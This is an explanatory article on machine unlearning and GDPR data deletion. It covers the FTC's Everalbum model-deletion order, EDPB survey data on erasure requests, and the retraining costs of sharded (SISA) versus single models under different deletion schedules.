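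The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the destruction of models in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which developed the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition, which it switched on for everyone except users in three US states and the EU. It also alleged that the company had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' uploads.

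The order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, however small the share of training data that came from users. It appears to be the first FTC settlement of this kind, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2021). SISA with random shards would not have helped, because every shard would have contained some users' photos. A company could limit the damage by training a separate module on each dataset, as FlexOlmo does, so that it could remove one module without changing the others. The order's definition leaves open whether the company could then keep using the rest of a combined system.

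### How many people ask

Most organisations receive few deletion requests. In 2025, regulators in the European Economic Area questioned organisations about erasure, and 764 replied. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reports that most had received no requests in the previous two years. About 70% received fewer than ten a year, even though regulators had often picked organisations with sensitive data or very large datasets.

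These figures probably understate the rate for a consumer business. More than half of the replies (431) came from public bodies, and citizens rarely ask public services to erase their data, while customers ask companies more readily. The regulators had contacted 7,943 organisations. Four of the regulators that contacted the most organisations had reply rates between 0.6% and 14%, and one suspected reason is that some organisations had no procedure for handling erasure requests. The survey also counted requests about any personal data, not just training data.

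Bourtoule and colleagues' figure of one request per million records is weak evidence of how often people will ask for their data to be deleted from training sets. It comes from a study of Google's search engine, where people ask the company to stop listing web pages that mention them. UK Biobank holds genetic and medical records of half a million volunteers, so the Google rate would predict about 0.5 withdrawals. But UK Biobank told researchers on a single project that "some participants" had withdrawn since the last review, in a notice that Ginart and colleagues reproduce.

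Seven regulators noticed that vulnerable people and their parents or guardians made more than their share of requests. About 42% of the organisations handled children's data. A developer who uses SISA could put children's records in a few shards to reduce retraining, as Bourtoule and colleagues suggest for any group with a high deletion rate. But these shards would lose data fastest, and children would be poorly represented in the others.

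Organisations tended to reject either almost none of the deletion requests they received or more than half of them, and the regulators who formally investigated found most refusals justified. When estimating the resources needed for deletion, an organisation should therefore count only the requests it expects to grant.

### Waiting for the next release

UK Biobank participants can withdraw at any time. UK Biobank collects the withdrawals and, after each review, notifies the research teams that use its data. Researchers have trained thousands of classifiers on the data, so one withdrawal can affect many models that UK Biobank does not control. In the text that Ginart and colleagues reproduce, UK Biobank asks researchers to stop using the withdrawn data but does not mention models they have already trained.

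Programmers can ask for their code to be left out of The Stack, a large public collection of source code for training language models. Its developers remove the code from the next version, and the terms of use require people who have downloaded the collection to move to the latest usable version. Models trained on an earlier version stay as they are. LAION publishes links to images instead of the images themselves, so an image that its owner takes offline disappears from future downloads but not from existing copies.

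CNIL similarly recommends that model developers give users an updated version after retraining and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it. This works only if the developer knows who has the model, and developers rarely know that when anyone can download it.

Between retrainings, or if retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL recommends filters that stop the system from outputting the person's data. It prefers general rules, such as detecting names and replacing them with pseudonyms, to a blacklist of people who have objected, because a blacklist can expose the people on it. If a system answers questions about everyone in a town except one resident, an outsider can guess that this resident asked for deletion. Filters leave the model unchanged, so they are not deletion as the first section defines it. A developer has to show that users can't get round them.

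Data is easiest to delete before training. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people can object while deletion is still an ordinary database operation. It also suggests letting people opt out without giving a reason. Both measures help only people who know that the organisation has their data, and people whose data was scraped from the web often do not.

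### Two requests a day

How long an organisation can wait affects how much retraining deletion requires more than any other factor. A company that grants two deletion requests a day, or 60 in a 30-day month, could train a single model or use SISA with 20 shards. With SISA, Bourtoule and colleagues' formula gives the expected share of the data that the company must retrain on after a batch of K random requests as 1 − (1 − 1/20)^K, ignoring the few deleted points.

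With daily deletion, K is 2 and the sharded model needs 0.0975 of a full retraining each day. Over 30 days that adds up to 2.9 full retrainings, compared with 30 for a single model. With monthly deletion, K is 60 and the sharded model needs 0.954 of a full retraining, compared with one for a single model.

| Time between deletions | Requests per batch | Full retrainings a month, single model | Full retrainings a month, 20 shards | Speed-up |
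|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 | 30 | 2.9 | 10.3 |
| 3 days | 6 | 10 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 days | 10 | 6 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 days | 20 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 30 days | 60 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

Waiting a month cuts the work by a factor of 30 for the single model but only by a factor of three for the shards. Sharding is therefore useful mainly when deletions must take effect quickly. A company that deletes monthly would save 5% of one retraining, but it would have lower accuracy and have to run 20 models for every prediction.

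Slicing does not change this conclusion. With many slices, the shards need about 2.0 retrainings a month for daily deletion and 0.83 for monthly deletion. Monthly deletion then saves 17%, but sharding still reduces accuracy. Slicing a single unsharded model would avoid that loss but would save almost nothing on a batch of 60 requests.

### What decides the design

The speed-up from sharding depends almost entirely on the average number of requests per shard in each batch. If an organisation with 20 shards gets ten requests a year and handles each one separately, that average is 0.05, and it needs the equivalent of half a full retraining a year instead of ten. But if a full retraining takes an hour, sharding saves nine and a half hours of computing a year, which does not justify running 20 models.

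The deadline matters most when retraining is slow. Suppose a full retraining takes ten days on the company's hardware. Daily deletion from a single model would then take 300 days of computing a month, which requires ten times as much hardware. Daily deletion with 20 shards would take 29 days, so the existing hardware would be busy almost all the time. Monthly deletion from a single model would take ten days, but to meet a one-month limit the company would have to start a retraining every 20 days, which takes 15 days of computing a month.

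The law rarely requires daily deletion, since the GDPR allows at least a month to respond. A company may still want to act faster if a model is revealing something harmful, as in CNIL's insurance example. It could filter the outputs at once and delete the data in the next retraining, which protects the person sooner than retraining a shard would.

Whether deletion needs extra computation depends on how long the model stays in use. A company that already retrains every month to include new data can leave out the records of people who have withdrawn. A company that keeps the same model for two years needs 24 additional retrainings to delete records monthly, or about 23 with shards. When the GDPR's extension applies, it could instead retrain every ten or eleven weeks, which would reduce the 24 to about ten.

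Whether sharding saves computation also depends on how many answers the company's model gives. Suppose the company trains on a million points for ten epochs, and that training on a point takes three times as much computation as a prediction. One retraining then equals 30 million predictions. With daily deletion, 20 shards save about 27 retrainings a month, or 812 million predictions, but each answer takes 19 extra predictions. The shards use less computation only if the model gives fewer than about 43 million answers a month. With monthly deletion, this limit falls to about 73,000 answers.

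A company that deletes data monthly could use more shards to speed up retraining, but it would need about 600 for a tenfold speed-up with 60 requests per batch. Most tasks have too little data per class for this. With a million examples in ten classes, 20 shards would give each model 5,000 examples per class. Bourtoule and colleagues lost less than two points of accuracy with about 3,000 per class in one experiment and 6,250 in another, but 17 to 19 points with 64. With 600 shards, each model would have only about 167 per class, much closer to the 64. The company would also have to search again for suitable training settings, because those that work for the full dataset, such as the number of epochs, may not suit small shards.

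Some other models, such as least-squares models and DaRE forests, can delete each record as the request arrives, so a company with tabular data doesn't need to choose between prompt deletion and an accurate model. Certified removal also deletes records at once, until its budget runs out. The LSUN model in the experiment by Guo and colleagues could handle more than 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining, which would take nearly 14 years at two requests a day. A company would probably replace the model long before then.

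The last factor is what the organisation has to prove, because the GDPR requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB commends organisations whose software automatically records each deletion. For a retrained model or shard, such a record can list the data used in each training run, and an auditor can check the code. For an approximate method without a proven bound, the record shows only that the organisation ran the method. The competition described earlier used 512 retrained networks to test whether such methods worked. An organisation that retrained monthly to handle deletions would take about 43 years to train that many.

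Regulators may not require proof that a person's data no longer influences a model. CNIL recommends that developers of generative models prepare a set of prompts to check whether a model has retained a person's data. This takes very little computation and addresses the legal question of whether someone can get the data out of the model. It cannot show that the data's influence is gone, and weak prompts can miss data that better ones would extract. An organisation that only needs to stop a model from revealing personal data can reasonably combine such checks with filters and periodic retraining. If it has promised participants that withdrawn data will no longer affect its models, it needs exact deletion or a proven bound on the data's remaining influence.
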